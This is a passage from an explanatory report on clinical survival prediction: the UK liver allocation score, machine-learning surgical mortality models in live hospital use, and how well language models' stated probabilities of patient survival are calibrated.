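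The *Financial Times* brought the problem to wider attention in November 2023. Its report, as recounted by Narayanan and colleagues, followed Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis who discovered by accident that the score existed. When she asked the health service to explain it, staff told her more than once that she wouldn't understand. Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and co-author of the cancer study, had built a web calculator with his team, and Meredith used it to work out how the score treated age. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, said in the same report that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were.

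### Wrong estimates and disputed targets

The cancer problem was mainly a question of whether M1 was right, so better data could in principle settle it. The age problem would remain even if every prediction in the table were perfect. The score would still rank the older patient first, because that patient would gain more days *within five years*. Someone has to decide whether the score should maximise days gained in that period.

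The designers chose five years partly because that much follow-up was readily available and more was not. That made sense in 2014, but the earliest patients in the registry had their transplants almost twenty years ago, so a ten-year M2 could now use real outcomes. A ten-year M1 would need an even longer extrapolation, but this would matter less because few patients would live that long without a transplant.

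There would still be other choices to make about what the scheme should aim for. The seven patient organisations want it to take account of quality of life on the list, because some patients wait for years with constant exhaustion, infections or itching and have little chance of a high score. Narayanan and colleagues warn that systems which adjust for quality of life can end up giving disabled people lower priority. The 2015 patient group also argued that younger patients have careers and contributions to society ahead of them. The argument about years of life doesn't depend on this claim, which may be hard to defend in public. Drezga-Kleiminger, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Use Behavioural Predictions in Organ Allocation?*, surveyed 172 UK adults, and only 21.2% thought that a patient's predicted contribution to society should count.

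M1's estimates for older patients could also be wrong, and the scheme makes some errors much easier to find than others. If M1 is too optimistic about a group, its members score low, stay on the list and die sooner than predicted, and the monitoring committee can count those deaths. The deaths contradict the prediction, unlike in emergency surgery, where predictions can be self-fulfilling. If M1 is too pessimistic, the patients score high and get a transplant, so nobody finds out how long they would have lived without one. A prediction of 263 days for older patients could be a year too low, and the monitoring reports would show little sign of it.

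M1 is also uncertain for younger patients, because more of their predicted survival falls after the second year, where the registry has little data. If the risk of death were constant, nearly 40% of a younger patient's predicted 861 days would fall in that period, compared with about 6% of a predicted 263 days. The simulated curve therefore affects the younger patient's score far more.

The 2022 version uses only registrations from before the scheme, and newer data would help only partly. Since 2018, offers have followed a known formula, which makes it easier to model who gets a transplant and should improve the weights. But surgeons still refuse offers for reasons that the registry may not capture, and patients with very high scores seldom wait long enough to show what would have happened without a transplant.

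Narayanan and colleagues propose three ways to reduce the age effect: collect more data, adjust the ranking so that recipients' ages match a distribution society considers fair, or stop using age as an input. They dislike the third option. Removing age would make M1 less accurate for everyone and leave the cap in place, and other inputs that vary with age could bring back part of the effect.

### Who checks the score

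The Liver Advisory Group writes the allocation policy. A smaller core group reviews it, a monitoring committee follows the results, and a separate clinical audit group at NHS Blood and Transplant approves each version. The organisation's statisticians fit the models, run the simulations and write the monitoring reports, so the people with the best access to the data are judging their own work. Rhiannon Taylor, for example, wrote the 2021 methods paper and co-wrote both the study of the first two years and the 90-month review.

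The people who oversee the scheme have found real faults in it. The committee noticed the shortage of offers to cancer patients more than three years before the *Lancet* published the outside analysis, though the new version was not used until October 2022. In May 2023, after discussions in the committee and the core group, NHS Blood and Transplant set one input, whether the patient was in hospital, to zero for patients without cancer, although it was a statistically significant predictor. The 90-month review also reports that an update to the kidney and pancreas schemes in September 2019 caused an "unexpected and untested change" to liver offering. The change altered the number of patients who appeared as named candidates, and staff removed it after eight days.

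Monitoring worked less well for age. The review reports that the ages of people who received livers from brain-dead donors changed significantly (p = 0.00066), while the ages of people joining the list stayed much the same. A committee that saw these figures could tell that the scheme had shifted livers between age groups, but it could not judge whether the shift was a fault because the committee had not set a target.

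Researchers could run invented patients through the algorithm and publish the results without waiting for real patients to die. Ian Rowe, a liver specialist in Leeds, sat on the working unit for the 2021 update and then co-authored the *Lancet* analysis, so the public criticism came partly from someone with inside knowledge. This probably helped, since few people outside the scheme would have known where to look.

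In April 2025 the seven patient organisations asked for peer review of the score's calculation and a clear public explanation of it, and asked whether the change for cancer patients had worked. NHS Blood and Transplant was then formally reviewing the scheme. It presented draft recommendations at two webinars that September, one for charities and one for patients and the public, as PSC Support's *NLOS* (2025) announced. The review was complete by December, and Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, named Rowe and Lisa Mumford, the organisation's head of transplant statistics, to lead the changes. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* (2025) notes that statisticians were still working out what effect the recommendations would have.

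The allocation policy that took effect on 3 October 2025 predates those changes. Its amendments cover how many livers a centre may accept at once and which livers surgeons should split between two patients. The score in use in 2026 therefore appears to be the 2022 version, with the hospital input set to zero and the five-year cap still in place.

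## Machine-learning mortality models in live hospital use

The models behind the UK liver scheme are regressions fitted to a national registry. Some hospitals now run machine-learning models on their own electronic records to estimate a patient's risk of death before an operation, without anyone typing in the details. A model that did well on old records can still fail in live use, for example because an input arrives too late or doctors ignore the result.

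### What tests on stored records leave out

*90-day mortality prediction in elective visceral surgery using machine learning* (Riepe, van de Water and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that estimates the risk of death within 90 days of planned major abdominal surgery. So far it has run only on stored records, not in live hospital use. The developers trained it on 5,813 operations at one university centre in Berlin and tested it themselves on 1,898 at another, where 74 patients died. The AUROC at the second centre was 0.86, no lower than at the first.

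A hospital using the model for upcoming operations would face problems that the test avoided. The researchers excluded 3,429 of 11,140 operations because they had too many gaps in the data or no recorded outcome. A live system would have to produce an estimate for many such patients or leave the surgeon without one. The most influential input was the Charlson index, a measure of a patient's other illnesses, which the researchers calculated retrospectively. In live use, someone would have to calculate it before the operation.

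### UCLA: fewer inputs and sicker patients

*Prospective validation and real-time implementation of an automated machine learning postoperative mortality prediction model* (Wingert, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a random forest that scores each patient from 0 to 1 for the risk of dying in hospital after surgery. The researchers developed the model on records from 2013 to 2018, then ran it on live records from May 2021 to December 2023 at the larger of the two hospitals of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). In that time the hospital performed 41,722 operations on 25,018 patients, and 740 patients died.

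| | Stored records | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 58 | 32 |
| Patients | Inpatients and outpatients from two hospitals and six outpatient centres | Adult inpatients at the larger hospital |
| Repeat operations | Included | First operation only |
| AUROC (95% interval) | 0.925 (0.900–0.947) | 0.870 (0.858–0.881) |

(The paper's abstract gives the live AUROC as 0.874.)

The model lost nearly half its inputs because each one had to pass through a real-time database with limited capacity. Most of these were timestamps that had little effect on the score. But the team also had to drop the code for the type of operation, because UCLA's staff enter it only after surgery. The original model had therefore been tested with information that nobody has when the decision is made. Another input, the patient's location before surgery, was unreliable because the records sometimes listed it as "perioperative"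 for people who had come from a ward or intensive care.

Wingert and colleagues call the fall in AUROC modest. In terms of pairs, the share in which the model ranked a survivor as higher risk than a patient who died rose from 7.5% to 13%. They think the missing inputs are the likely cause, but the change of patients could explain much of it. Outpatients rarely die and are easy to recognise as low-risk, so including them makes ranking easier. Suppose a model has an AUROC of 0.87 among inpatients and ranks every outpatient below every patient who died. If outpatients make up 42% of the survivors, its overall AUROC is

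0.42 × 1 + 0.58 × 0.87 = 0.925

with no change to the model at all. Running both versions on the same inpatients would show how much the missing inputs mattered.

### A score that is not a probability

UCLA's score ranks patients well, but it can't be read as a chance of survival. Wingert and colleagues state that a score above 0.5 does not mean a 50% chance of death. The average score during live use was 0.3. If the scores were probabilities, that average would have meant more than 10,000 expected deaths among the 41,722 operations.

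The Brier score shows the same thing. It was 0.124, worse than the 0.017 that would have come from giving every patient the average risk of 1.8%. The paper nevertheless concludes that the model is better calibrated than the ASA grade, the anaesthetist's rating of general health, because it gives the ASA grade a Brier score of 8.5. No set of probabilities can score above 1. The researchers seem to have entered the grades, which run from 1 to 5, as if they were probabilities, so that a grade 3 patient who survived added 9 to the total. Doing this with the paper's counts of patients in each grade gives almost exactly 8.5. The comparison therefore can't show which is better calibrated, and the paper gives no calibration slope.

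At the cut-off that best separated the two groups, the live results work out roughly like this for every 1,000 patients:

| | Died | Survived |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high-risk | 15 | 246 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 736 |

Only 5.8% of the flagged patients died. UCLA used a slightly stricter cut-off for the list it showed to doctors, so mortality among listed patients was probably somewhat higher. Still, a patient on the list, which was headed "High Risk for Mortality", could have a better than 90% chance of leaving hospital alive.

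The team has the outcomes, so it could recalibrate the scores into probabilities, as in the EuroSCORE examples. It didn't need to for this purpose, because a good ranking is enough to list the patients who deserve a second look. Discussing whether to operate does require a probability.

The model's advantage over the ASA grade, an anaesthetist's one-digit judgement, also depends on the measure. The grade's AUROC was 0.814, clearly lower than the model's. But the two were close on the area under the precision–recall curve, which mainly reflects how many flagged patients die. The model scored 0.111 and the grade 0.103.

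### What doctors did with the list

From March 2022, patients who scored above 0.5 appeared on a list in the electronic record. One anaesthetist on each weekday shift was assigned to review it, and about ten people took turns. The software sent data for all eligible cases, on average 16 hours before the operation.

Doctors used the model much less than the team had hoped. They returned only 9.4% of the optional surveys. These covered 260 cases, and in 35 of them doctors reported doing something in response to the model, such as ordering another test or recommending a particular anaesthetic. Mortality did not change detectably among high-risk patients or overall, and with so few changes in care, it could hardly have done so. If about 6% of those 35 patients would otherwise have died, saving every one who would have died would have prevented about two deaths.

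The patients whose care did change had more complications than the others, presumably because doctors changed care for the sickest. Wingert and colleagues warn against drawing any conclusion from this. They also describe a problem that a later, more successful version could face. If the list prompted care that saved lives, a routine recalibration would lower the flagged patients' scores, take them off the list and end that care.

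The same group built the model, installed it and tested it.

### Estimates that use the operation itself

UCLA's score uses information available before the operation, whereas the fictional DARIUS revised its estimate during surgery, halving a patient's predicted chance of survival. The nearest real equivalent to DARIUS is PRIME-MoE. *Development and Validation of a Mixture-of-Experts–Based Model* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested it on the records of 173,990 operations, but it has not run live in a hospital.

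PRIME-MoE divides an operation into five-minute intervals. The data for each interval include heart rate, blood pressure, oxygen levels and drugs, among others, with a marker for each value that was not measured in that interval. Four small neural networks process the intervals in order, each keeping a running memory of the earlier ones. A further network, the router, sets the weight of each network's output based on facts known before the operation, such as the type of surgery and the ASA grade. The model then combines the weighted result with the patient's age, blood tests and other details to estimate the risk of death before discharge.

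Because the networks process data forwards in time, such a model could produce a new estimate every five minutes. Huang and colleagues tested it at only two points, the end of the operation and 30 minutes earlier. Without the last half hour of data, the AUROC fell only from 0.937 to 0.931 in Seoul and from 0.907 to 0.902 in Chengdu, the two cities whose hospitals supplied the data. Most of the information the model uses therefore appears to be available 30 minutes before the operation ends.

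A live test would be harder. The researchers filled in missing readings by drawing a straight line between the readings before and after, but during an operation the later reading does not exist yet. If they filled the gaps before cutting off the last half hour, as the paper's description suggests, the earlier estimates may have used a little information from the future. They also counted back 30 minutes from the end of the operation, a time that isn't known while surgery is under way.

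### Calibration at two hospitals

Huang and colleagues trained one version of PRIME-MoE on each hospital's data and tested both versions at both hospitals. The last column below is calculated from the slope and intercept:

| Trained in | Tested in | Deaths / operations | AUROC | Slope | Intercept | True risk when the model gives 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul | Seoul | 128 / 19,743 | 0.937 | 0.35 | −4.06 | 3.6% |
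| Chengdu | Chengdu | 53 / 14,749 | 0.907 | 0.40 | −4.11 | 3.8% |
| Seoul | Chengdu | 53 / 14,749 | 0.878 | 0.28 | −4.63 | 1.8% |
| Chengdu | Seoul | 128 / 19,743 | 0.908 | 0.49 | −3.85 | 5.9% |

The targets for the slope and intercept are 1 and 0. For the Seoul model at home, the calculation for a patient with a stated risk of 90% is

logit(true risk) = −4.06 + 0.35 × logit(0.90) = −3.29

which is a risk of 3.6%. A surgeon who took the output at face value would tell this patient's family to expect a 10% chance of survival, when the real figure was about 96%. The straight-line formula may fit poorly at such extremes, and 53 deaths are few for estimating a slope, but no plausible correction would rescue the 90%.

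The paper rightly concludes that hospitals should recalibrate the model locally, but its own figures show that moving the model between sites explains only a small part of its poor calibration. The model was already badly calibrated in the hospitals where it was trained, and its calibration slope improved in one of the two transfers.

A likely cause of the model's high estimates is the way Huang and colleagues trained it. Only about one patient in 200 died, so a network can do well in training by predicting that everyone survives. To prevent this, they gave deaths extra weight, which pushes every estimate up. If each death counts 100 times, the model's odds come out about 100 times too high, and a true risk of 1% appears as 50%. Developers who know the weight can correct the estimates by dividing the odds by it. The low calibration slopes also suggest overfitting.

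The AUROCs may also be slightly too high. According to the paper, the team set aside 20% of patients for tuning and 10% for the final test, yet the test results cover 20% of the operations. This could be an error in the description. But if the results come from the tuning group, the researchers had already used those patients to decide when to stop training.

Even with perfect calibration, alarms based on the model would mostly be false. At a threshold that flagged 43 of the 53 patients who died in Chengdu, it raised 127 false alarms per 1,000 operations, and 2.2% of the flagged patients died. In Seoul, a similar setting gave 59 false alarms per 1,000, and 8.1% of the flagged patients died. As at UCLA, the ASA grade alone did surprisingly well on the precision–recall measure, scoring 0.224 in Seoul against the model's 0.222.

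An estimate that uses data from the operation is also harder to act on. Giving a drug that raises blood pressure can increase the predicted risk, because the patients who need it are usually unstable. Withholding the drug might lower the model's estimate while making the patient worse off. Huang and colleagues warn against reading the inputs as causes and say that a model would have to account for treatment to answer causal questions. DARIUS needed that kind of model to choose between two patients.

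As at UCLA, the developers did the testing.

### What local recalibration achieved for PERISCOPE

PERISCOPE predicts infection within 30 days of surgery, not death, but it is a useful case because its developers adapted it to new hospitals before putting it into use there. Van der Meijden, van Boekel and colleagues developed it at Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands, then tried it on old records from Radboud University Medical Center, also in the Netherlands, and a hospital in Genk, Belgium (*AI-based Postoperative Infection Prediction*). At each new hospital, they adjusted the model using records from earlier patients and tested it on records from the two most recent years.

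Infection rates in the test data were 14% at both Dutch hospitals and 4% in Genk. A model that applied the Dutch average in Genk would predict 140 infections per 1,000 patients, compared with the 40 per 1,000 that occurred. The adjusted versions ranked patients by risk most accurately at every site, with AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.91.

The team calls this recalibration, but it included refitting the model's weights. Simple recalibration doesn't change the AUROC, so any gain in ranking must have come from the refitting. This means the same facts about a patient predicted infection differently in different hospitals. Refitting also needs more local data than simple recalibration, so small hospitals would find it harder.

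The abstract reports no calibration slopes or curves, so PERISCOPE is evidence that local data can improve ranking, but it doesn't show how accurate the resulting percentages were. The study counted an infection if someone had registered it or if the patient needed treatment for it, so part of the gap between 4% and 14% could come from what hospitals record. A model refitted to local records would learn those recording habits along with the local risk. Mortality models mostly avoid this problem because deaths are much harder to miss.

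### Better outcomes after a Danish model arrived

A Danish team used a model to decide how much care patients received. The model estimates the risk of death within one year of colorectal cancer surgery. Rosen, Ose and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in 2025. According to the review *Artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer multidisciplinary decision-making*, they developed the model on registry data from 18,403 patients, validated it on another 806 and then used it to guide the care of 194.

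The model placed each of the 194 patients in one of four risk groups, and the higher-risk groups had more intensive care packages. The University of Copenhagen's *Cancer patients experience fewer complications with help from artificial intelligence* (2025) says that these packages included physical training and nutrition, and that the tool can also help decide who needs home visits. The patients all came from Zealand University Hospital, where some of the developers work.

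| Outcome | Standard care | Care guided by the model |
|---|---|---|
| Severe complications | 28.0% | 19.1% |
| Any medical complication | 37.3% | 23.7% |

Readmissions also fell, by 35%. About 37 of the 194 patients had severe complications, compared with 54 expected at the old rate. If the comparison group was the 806 validation patients, the 95% interval for the fall in severe complications is about 3 to 15 percentage points, before adjusting for differences between the patients. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall.

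The harder problem is that this was a before-and-after comparison in which patients were not randomly assigned to either kind of care. Anything else that changed at the hospital in the meantime could have contributed to the result. Surgeons may have improved, the later patients may have been fitter, or staff may have recorded complications differently.

The packages of care are an even more obvious explanation. As *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* points out, the design cannot separate the AI's effect from that of the care that came with it. Exercise and better nutrition before surgery might have helped just as much if a nurse had sorted the patients with a short checklist, or if everyone had received the fullest package. Ismail Gögenur, a surgeon who helped lead the work, told the university that the AI tool had reduced complications and readmissions. The results are consistent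 with his claim, but they support the programme as a whole rather than the tool alone.

These results support the accuracy of the model's probabilities even less. If every one-year risk it gave had been twice the true figure, more patients would have landed in the high-risk groups and received more training and follow-up. If that care works, complications would have fallen further, and the miscalibrated model would have looked better than an accurate one. Checking the probabilities requires comparing predicted deaths with actual deaths at one year. The 806 patients are the right group for this if their care did not depend on the model. Among the 194, fewer deaths than predicted could mean either that the care worked or that the model had overestimated the risk from the start.

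A randomised trial could separate the model's effect from that of the care. Ugeskriftet, a Danish medical journal, reports that Gögenur's group has planned one in Danish hospitals, called AIDPRO-CRC. Veeva's listing, *The AIDPRO-CRC Trial*, describes a comparison of surgeons who assess a patient's risk unaided with surgeons who use the model. Care is tailored to the patient's risk, so if patients do better when surgeons have the model, the improvement can be attributed to it. A good result would show that the model helps surgeons make better decisions, but the accuracy of its one-year percentages would still need a separate check.

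### ORACLE: doctors who had the model's help

ORACLE, a randomised trial at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis, tested whether a model improves doctors' predictions. The hospital's telemedicine team monitors operations remotely and reviews patients' records. According to *Effect of Machine Learning on Anaesthesiology Clinician Prediction of Postoperative Complications* (2024), team members reviewed some records with the model's output and others without it, then predicted complications including death and acute kidney injury. *Application of AI Models for Preventing Surgical Complications* (Mevik, Woldaregay and colleagues, 2026) reports that the trial had 5,071 patients.

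The *Protocol for the perioperative outcome risk assessment with computer learning enhancement* says that researchers trained the models on about 110,000 adults who had surgery between 2012 and 2016 at the same hospital where the models were later tested. Even so, *Effect of machine learning models on clinician prediction of postoperative complications* (2024) reports that the model's help did not improve the clinicians' performance.

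The review *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* attributes this to anchoring, meaning that the clinicians held on to their own predictions. That fits with the SORT study described earlier, in which a formula combining clinicians' estimates with a score did better than either alone. A formula gives each source a fixed weight, whereas people who see a number on a screen can ignore it, which is perhaps what happened in St Louis.

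Random assignment makes this result more trustworthy than a before-and-after comparison, because the patients in the two groups should have been alike and any clear difference in accuracy could be attributed to the model. But the trial measured doctors' predictions, so it doesn't show whether patients would have done better or worse. It also doesn't show that the models were inaccurate, because even accurate estimates would have had no effect if doctors disregarded them.

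The trial may also have been too small to detect a modest benefit for predictions of death. If 2% of the patients died, each group would have had about 50 deaths. The margin of error on the difference between the groups' AUROCs would then be about ±0.09, and few prediction tools improve on an experienced doctor by that much. Again, the models, clinicians and patients all came from one hospital.

### How few models get this far

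Mevik and colleagues searched for prospective patient studies of AI models meant to prevent surgical complications. They screened 275 records and included 19. Nineteen studies is a small literature for a field that constantly publishes new models. The proportion included is not a success rate for models, because some of the 275 records would have been irrelevant and others may have concerned the same model.

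Few of the 19 studies reviewed by Mevik and colleagues tested mortality models. Eleven tested the Hypotension Prediction Index, which warns anaesthetists that a patient's blood pressure is about to fall. Its manufacturer, Edwards Lifesciences, funded seven of the eleven. Eight of the 19 were randomised trials, mostly of this index. ORACLE was by far the largest study, and the next largest enrolled 702 patients. Mevik and colleagues credit only one of the 19 with external validation, a 2013 study of the American College of Surgeons' risk calculator, which is a traditional statistical model. None of the 19 met every item on the reviewers' reporting checklist.

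Research on stored records has a similar weakness. *Advancing Perioperative Medicine With AI* cites a review of 103 machine-learning tools that predict outcomes around surgery. Researchers had validated 75% of them at a single centre and only 13% externally.

One of the 19 studies tested MySurgeryRisk, a University of Florida system that estimates the risk of death and several complications. Ren, Loftus and colleagues (2022), in *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data*, developed and tested it on 74,417 operations, including a prospective phase. Its predictions were as accurate as surgeons' predictions. This was another test by the developers. Matching surgeons is a modest achievement for a system that needs 135 inputs, although it doesn't take up a surgeon's time.

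Mevik and colleagues probably missed some studies. Their search ended in January 2025, before the UCLA and Danish results appeared. Their list also lacks a large earlier study from the University of Pittsburgh and its hospital network, UPMC, that seems to meet their criteria. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Model to Identify Patients* describes a model, built with data from 1,477,561 patients, that estimates the risk of death within 30 days. According to Medical Xpress' *Researchers use machine learning to identify high-risk surgery patients* (2023), the model was tested prospectively on 206,353 patients, about five times the number of operations in UCLA's live period.

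The Pittsburgh developers, who also ran the test, report that doctors have often used the model to discuss with patients whether surgery is the best option. This is closer to the intended use of a survival estimate than anything UCLA's list was for. As with emergency laparotomy, though, a test that counts deaths after surgery will miss any patient who decides against the operation because of a high predicted risk of death.

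## Language models that state a patient's chance of survival

The models covered so far learned from patient records that showed whether each patient survived. A general-purpose language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in huge amounts of text. If a doctor gives it a patient's notes and asks for the chance of surviving an operation, it will usually produce a percentage. Nobody fitted that percentage to patients' outcomes, so there is no reason to expect it to be calibrated until someone has tested it.

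### Three ways to get a probability

A surgeon wants to know the chance that a 74-year-old woman with a perforated bowel, low blood pressure and moderate kidney disease will be alive 30 days after an emergency laparotomy. The figures in this example are invented.

The surgeon can ask the model for a percentage, and it writes an answer such as "75%". This is called a verbalised probability, and the model produces it one token at a time, like any other text.

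Software can also ask whether she will be alive at 30 days, allow only "yes" or "no", and read the probability that the model assigns to each word. If the raw score for "yes" is 0.57 higher than the score for "no", the answer probability is

P(yes) = 1 / (1 + e^−0.57) = 64%

The software can also send the same question 20 times, let the model reason before each answer, and count the "yes" answers. If there are 18, the estimate is 90%, with a 95% interval from about 68% to 99%.

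If the model answers without reasoning first, counting its answers over repeated queries should give nearly the same figure as reading the answer's probability directly. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) notes that token probabilities approximate how often each answer would appear if the query were repeated. The figure also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly the model favours its most likely token. Lowering it from 1 to 0.7 would turn the woman's 64% into 69%.

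Reasoning separates the two methods, because the count then averages over many different lines of reasoning r:

share of "yes" answers ≈ Σ P(r) × P(yes | r)

If a model always picks the more likely outcome, asking it 20 times whether a patient with a 75% chance of survival will live would produce 20 "yes" answers. That count would measure the model's consistency, not the patient's chance of survival.

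*TRIAGE* (Jang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) measured how reasoning changed the survival estimates of gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and run, for 3,228 intensive care patients in the MIMIC-III research database. The probability of the model's chosen answer ranged widely between 50% and 100% when it answered directly, but never fell below 99.98% when it reasoned first. Every patient's estimated chance of survival was then close to 0% or 100%, which made the estimates almost useless for ranking patients. In 71.7% of cases, the reasoning ended with an explicit verdict, such as that the patient would probably die, and the answer repeated it.

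Researchers disagree about which method is best, partly because they have tested different set-ups. Gu, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Medical Predictions of Large Language Models*, found answer probabilities more reliable than stated probabilities across six open models and five medical datasets. Bentegeac (2025) also prefers answer probabilities for medical questions. For models that reason first, Jang and colleagues found the stated figure more practical, because counting repeated answers did better only at around 30 answers per patient. Gao, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty estimation in diagnosis generation from large language models*, warn in their subtitle that "next-word probability is not pre-test probability", meaning a patient's chance of having a disease before a test. A model's confidence in a word is a different quantity from a patient's risk, and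 only outcome data can show whether the two match.

### GPT-4 and the notes of surgical patients

In the best-known surgical test, published in *JAMA Surgery* in June 2024 as *Large Language Model Capabilities in Perioperative Risk Prediction and Prognostication*, Chung, Fong and colleagues gave GPT-4 Turbo a description of each planned procedure and either up to ten earlier clinical notes or a summary of them. The patients had surgery at three Seattle hospitals between April 2021 and May 2023. The model's eight tasks were to assign the ASA grade, predict hospital admission, intensive care admission, unplanned admission and death in hospital, and predict the length of three kinds of stay.

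The model predicted deaths by answering yes or no. On 576 cases, its best F1 score was 0.86 (95% interval 0.83 to 0.89), compared with 0.49 for random guessing. It needed 10 or 20 worked examples in the prompt to reach that score. With a summary and no examples, it scored 0.74.

Those results depend on an artificial mix of patients. Only 0.3% of the original cases ended in death, so the researchers built a test set in which half the patients died. Their preprint reports that the model correctly identified at least 93% of the patients who died and at most 81% of those who survived. Among 10,000 patients with the original death rate, about 30 would die. At the reported accuracy, the model would flag about 28 of them, along with nearly 1,900 survivors. Only 1.5% of the flagged patients would die, and the F1 score for deaths would drop to about 0.03. Chung and colleagues acknowledge the difference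 in death rates and call for large prospective tests.

A yes-or-no answer also can't distinguish a 55% chance of survival from a 95% one, so the study didn't measure calibration. If the researchers had asked for percentages, the worked examples might have distorted them, because the examples also came from a balanced mix of deaths and survivors. The model did poorly when it had to produce numbers. Its best predictions of time in the recovery room were off by 49 minutes on average, compared with 36 minutes if it had simply predicted the average stay for every patient. Chung and colleagues concluded that language models still did worse than dedicated models built on tabular data.

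### Later tests in surgery and intensive care

Later surgical studies have mostly adapted the model to the task. *Predicting 30-Day Postoperative Mortality and American Society of Anesthesiologists Physical Status* tested a version of LLaMA, Meta's open model, that looks up relevant medical text before it answers. It reports that this version predicted death better than conventional machine learning did. WashU's *Foundation AI model predicts postoperative risks from clinical notes* describes language models that researchers tailored to surgical notes to predict complications. According to Periop Leader (2025), these models were more accurate and precise than the American College of Surgeons' risk calculator, but the calculator was more sensitive, meaning it missed fewer patients who went on to have complications.

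The most detailed calibration results come from intensive care. Jang and colleagues asked two general-purpose models for the risk of death in hospital and compared them with neural networks trained for the purpose. The last column shows the Brier score from giving every patient the average risk, calculated from each dataset's death rate:

| Dataset | Language model | AUROC | AUROC of best specialised network | Brier score | Brier score of average risk |
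|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P12 | GPT-5.1 | 0.839 | 0.878 | 0.103 | 0.122 |
| P12 | gpt-oss-120b | 0.812 | 0.878 | 0.185 | 0.122 |
| MIMIC-III | gpt-oss-120b | 0.766 | 0.855 | 0.174 | 0.115 |
| MIMIC-IV | gpt-oss-120b | 0.708 | 0.886 | 0.161 | 0.116 |
| eICU | gpt-oss-120b | 0.795 | 0.853 | 0.165 | 0.145 |

gpt-oss-120b ranked patients by risk fairly well, but on all four datasets its stated risks were less accurate than giving every patient the same figure. GPT-5.1's stated risks were closer to observed death rates, differing by an average of 8.5 percentage points, compared with 26.3 for gpt-oss-120b on the same patients. The specialised networks had an advantage because they had trained on other patients from the same datasets.

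Jang and colleagues then trained a much smaller language model, TRIAGE, on patients' outcomes. The model writes a case for survival and a case for death, and the software reads the answer probability before the model writes a verdict that would determine it. TRIAGE reached an AUROC of 0.873 on P12, with an average calibration error of 4.4 points. A language model can therefore produce useful probabilities, but this one needed task-specific training, which general-purpose models are supposed to avoid. The paper gives no calibration results for the specialised networks, so it doesn't show whether TRIAGE's probabilities are better than theirs.

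Other comparisons are smaller or harder to interpret. *A Multimodal Deep Learning Framework for Predicting ICU Deterioration* (2026) compared GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and four clinicians with a trained model. Both language models were worse than the trained model at predicting death in one benchmark and better in another.

In *GPT-4 as a Clinical Decision Support Tool in Ischemic Stroke Management*, GPT-4 predicted death within 90 days with an AUROC of 0.89, compared with 0.70 and 0.77 for two trained models. But it gave the survivors an average risk of death of 31.5%, and its average for all patients must have been higher. Its estimates were therefore too high overall unless about a third or more of the patients died. Amacher, Arpagaus and colleagues, in *Prediction of outcomes after cardiac arrest by a generative artificial intelligence model*, found GPT-4 comparable to established scores,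 but its output frequently contained made-up content.

### Round numbers and changes of wording

Language models often state the same probability for many patients. In the MIMIC-III test without reasoning, gpt-oss-120b gave 37% of patients exactly the same figure, and seven figures covered 75.3% of all patients. Patients with the same figure can't be ranked against each other. The stated probability took 55 different values across these patients, compared with 1,375 for the answer probability.

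The models' round numbers most likely come from the text they learned from. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that people treat multiples of 5 as round numbers and use them when they don't know the exact value or don't need it. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a study in which models' stated confidence in their answers was mostly between 80% and 100%, and mostly a multiple of 5. Chung and colleagues saw similar clustering in predicted lengths of stay and suspected that GPT-4 had memorised typical figures from hospital websites and textbooks.

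Rounding a surgical patient's chance of survival is most misleading when that chance is high. Rounded to the nearest 5%, risks of death of 3% and 7% both become 95% survival, although the NELA threshold of 5% would put only the second patient in the high-risk group. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) includes a prompt asking the model not to favour round numbers unnecessarily. Such a prompt might change 95% to 94%, but the new figure would be better informed only if it also reflected differences between patients.

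The wording of a request can change the result even when the patient's details stay the same. Jang and colleagues added one sentence telling gpt-oss-120b to weigh the evidence for survival and for death. They then estimated risk by counting ten answers per patient. The average calibration error fell from 23.6 to 20.5 points, and the AUROC barely changed. No wording works best everywhere. *Hearsay or Fact?* reports that asking GPT-4 for four possible answers at once, each with a probability, improved calibration on two sets of general questions and worsened it on a third.

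The order of the facts may also affect the estimate. Chung and colleagues cite evidence that language models give more weight to the beginning and end of a long input, so a remark about frailty could have less influence in the middle of ten notes. They suggest this as one reason summaries sometimes worked better than full notes. TRIAGE assesses each patient twice, once with the case for death first and once with the case for survival first, and averages the two results. A hospital could test any model for order effects by shuffling the notes and comparing the percentages.

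Replacing the percentage with a word would add another source of error. Jackson, Andreadis and Ancker (2025), in *Large Language Models and Communication of Medical Probabilities*, note that patients differ widely in how they interpret terms such as "rare" and "common", and often don't interpret them as officially defined. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) tests models by asking them to convert a number into a word and then, in a separate query, to convert the word back into a number. The difference between the two numbers is a simple measure of the information lost by using the word.

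### What recalibration can repair

A hospital with enough recorded outcomes can recalibrate a language model's estimates as it would any other score. Platt scaling adjusts the intercept and slope, as in the EuroSCORE examples. Isotonic regression fits a stepped curve to the observed death rates and never reverses the order of two patients. *Transparent Early ICU Mortality Prediction with Clinical Transformer and Per-Case Modality Attribution* (2025) used isotonic regression on a small language model trained to predict death from clinical notes, which had been overconfident at high risks. After recalibration, the model's calibration slope on test patients was 1.003 (95% interval 0.886 to 1.135), very close to the ideal value of 1.

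The correction may not carry over to other hospitals. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) shows this for an intensive care model that isn't a language model. The model's raw estimates were too high. Platt scaling with data from one database cut its Brier score in another from 0.174 to 0.088, but the calibration slope there was only 0.72, which means the estimates were still too extreme.

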